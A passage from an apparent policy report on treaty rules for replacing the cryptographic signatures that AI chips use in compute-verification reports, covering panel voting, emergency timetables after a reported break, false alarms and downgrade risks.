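Its rules should be in writing before the first crisis. When CIRG, the volunteer review group, appeared in November 2026, its website did not explain how it would choose incidents or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Volunteers can settle such questions as they go, but rival states would dispute each one.

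Suppose the panel has seven members, two from each state and three from neutral countries. The annex could then define what counts as a trigger. The thresholds and deadlines here are assumptions.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Routine review every two years | The panel tests every algorithm with the newest AI models and updates the reserves |
| A published attack that needs fewer than 2<sup>128</sup> operations | Planned replacement within two years |
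| A warning from one state, without an explanation | The chips add a reserve signature within 90 days |
| A report of working forgeries that any three panel members find credible | Emergency procedure, starting the same day |

In a planned replacement, the old and new algorithms should run together for a fixed period. Six months would match the chemical treaty's normal notice period. During the overlap, every chip that has enrolled a new key signs with both algorithms, and the inspecting state requires both signatures. After the end date, the inspecting state rejects the old signature on new reports but keeps the software for checking old signatures in the archive. Barker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for Triple DES, in which a system no longer encrypts new data with it but still decrypts old files.

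Secret evidence is the hardest part to draft. A state may learn of an attack from its intelligence agency and refuse to explain it, much as the US government withheld the details in December 2026. If the treaty gave such warnings no effect, both states might go on using a scheme that one of them knew to be broken, but if it gave them unlimited effect, either state could halt verification by claiming to know of an attack. Under the rules in the table, an unexplained warning can therefore add a signature but never remove a check. The state that gives the warning could also pay the other's costs, which would discourage frivolous warnings. To get a stronger response, it would have to solve a test key that the panel had published.

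A party may also refuse to carry out a change that the rules allow. If the only remedy is to leave the treaty, the other party will probably tolerate the refusal. The drafters should specify a milder remedy that takes effect automatically. For example, from the switch date, the inspecting state could treat the refusing party's reports as unsigned and make one extra inspection of each large site every week, which most hosts would find more burdensome than switching.

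### Majority or veto

A treaty with only two parties needs the neutral panel members to make a majority possible. The main argument for majority rule is speed, but it also protects against a state that has secretly broken the old algorithm. Such a state has the best reason to block a change, and a veto would let it keep using its attack indefinitely.

Supporters of a veto can answer that the algorithms run in each state's own data centers and protect its own secrets. A majority might impose a scheme with a planted weakness, as Dual EC DRBG probably had. A great power that was outvoted might leave the treaty, and many governments would not sign a treaty that let a majority choose their algorithms.

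These arguments apply to different kinds of change. If the inspecting state requires every signature on a report to be valid, removing a signature scheme can make forgery easier, but adding one cannot unless the new software has a flaw. The treaty could therefore let either state, or a majority of the panel, add a scheme from the reserve list, but require both states to agree before removing a scheme or putting a new one on that list. A state that secretly knew how to break a scheme could then block its removal, but could not stop a sound scheme from being added beside it. The same rule suits encryption if the hybrid combines its keys properly.

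The disadvantage is that old schemes may accumulate, because one state can block their removal. That wastes some storage and processing time, but little compared with the benefit of a rule that both sides might accept.

### The first days after a report of a break

Suppose someone reports that ML-DSA signatures can be forged, and three panel members find this credible. ML-DSA is one of the two kinds of signature on every chip report. The timetable is again an assumption.

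| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| First 6 hours | The panel alerts both governments by telephone and in person |
| Same day | Both states freeze enrolment and accept no new chip keys, certificates or software updates |
| Within 24 hours | The archive anchors all its records, the register of chip keys and the list of approved software |
| Days 2 to 5 | Inspectors reach the largest sites, read the power meters and begin rerunning sampled jobs |
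| Day 14 | The panel confirms the report, rejects it or asks for more time |
| After confirmation | Inspectors re-enrol the chips in a set order |

An alert that an algorithm may be broken has to be sent through a channel that doesn't rely on that algorithm. Barker and colleagues warn that a protocol is in serious trouble if one fixed algorithm protects the choice of all the others and then fails. An emergency message signed only with ML-DSA would have the same problem, because anyone who could break ML-DSA could forge a false alarm or a false all-clear.

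The freeze stops a forger from using a broken old key to vouch for a false new one. The emergency anchor adds only a few hours of protection for chip reports, which the archive already anchors every evening. Its main value is for the register and the software list, because a forger who altered either during the confusion could benefit for years.

As long as the second signature is sound, reports remain good evidence and the host can keep working normally. If both signature schemes are in doubt, the time left to respond depends on the size of the fleet. A million chips of the speed assumed earlier would reach the treaty's limit in little more than a day. Inspectors could not re-enrol them in that time, but they could unplug the fast cables that join the chips into large clusters, leaving groups of at most 10,000. Each group would then need four months to complete a forbidden run alone. The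 host could keep slow connections for its customers, although better methods of training over slow links would make this less safe.

Inspectors should re-enrol in this order:

1. The root and update keys, because a forger who has one of them can undermine every chip.
2. Chips in the clusters that the host most needs to reconnect.
3. Chips in smaller or isolated groups.

Chips that cannot take a new key should stay switched off and sealed until the host replaces them. At the pace assumed earlier, 25 inspectors working eight hours a day would re-enrol 144,000 chips in the first 30 days. That is only about a seventh of a million, so the states should agree which chips to re-enrol first before an emergency happens.

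### False alarms

Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. Yilei Chen's claimed attack on lattices in 2024 stood for about a week. In late November 2026, rumors spread online that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Otto reports that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase found no public information to confirm them. Governments confirmed a discovery within days, but most of the public evidence suggested that it affected elliptic curves. A treaty commission that had reacted to the rumors by moving from RSA to P-256, which uses elliptic curves, would probably have chosen the weaker scheme.

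A host could also raise a false alarm deliberately. Suppose an alarm suspended verification while the panel investigated, and the panel took a week to find that the alarm was false. A host with a million chips could perform more than five times the permitted number of operations in that week.

The main safeguard is that an alarm can only add checks. Chips keep sending reports with the suspect signature, and the archive keeps storing them. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the test ban network's data center leaves data with failed signatures out of its search for explosions. That rule is sensible when one station has a fault, but if an alarm invalidated every signature at once, the rule would exclude the whole network's data. A treaty archive should instead mark reports with suspect signatures as doubtful and compare them with physical evidence, much as the test ban network already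 compares each station's signals with those of the others.

Any pause in inspections also needs an end date. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

The inspecting state has its own reason to raise false alarms, because they would bring its inspectors into the rival's data centers. Extra inspections should therefore be limited in number and apply equally to both states, and the panel should choose the sites at random. Heavy penalties for mistaken alarms might discourage a state with real but incomplete evidence from reporting it, so a limit of two unexplained warnings per state each year would be safer.

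### The case against agility

Some engineers regard replaceable algorithms as an inherent weakness because each option adds code, and an attacker needs only one mistake in it. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that agility adds complexity, that optional features may get little use, and that complicated algorithm negotiation invites downgrade attacks.

In 2015 researchers showed that such an attack could push connections to many websites down to 512-bit RSA keys, a size that US export rules had made common in the 1990s. Software still supported these keys long after anyone needed them. WireGuard, a popular program for encrypted links, avoids this problem by offering a single set of algorithms. If one of those algorithms proves insecure, every user has to install a new version.

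A treaty cannot copy WireGuard completely, because some chips cannot accept a new version and a rival may refuse to install one. But most of the danger comes from letting computers choose among algorithms, and treaty chips don't have to choose, because the inspecting state's register already fixes the algorithms for each chip. The annex can allow only a few reserve algorithms, and the software can reject everything else.

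The reserve scheme still adds code that chips would rarely run. Both states should therefore use it for one week every year, alongside the regular signatures. This would expose faults while the older schemes still worked and show how long a real switch would take.

An attacker who forged the commission's order to switch algorithms could move a million chips to a flawed scheme in one day. Chips should accept such an order only if both states have signed it with separate keys and it names a scheme that both have already tested.
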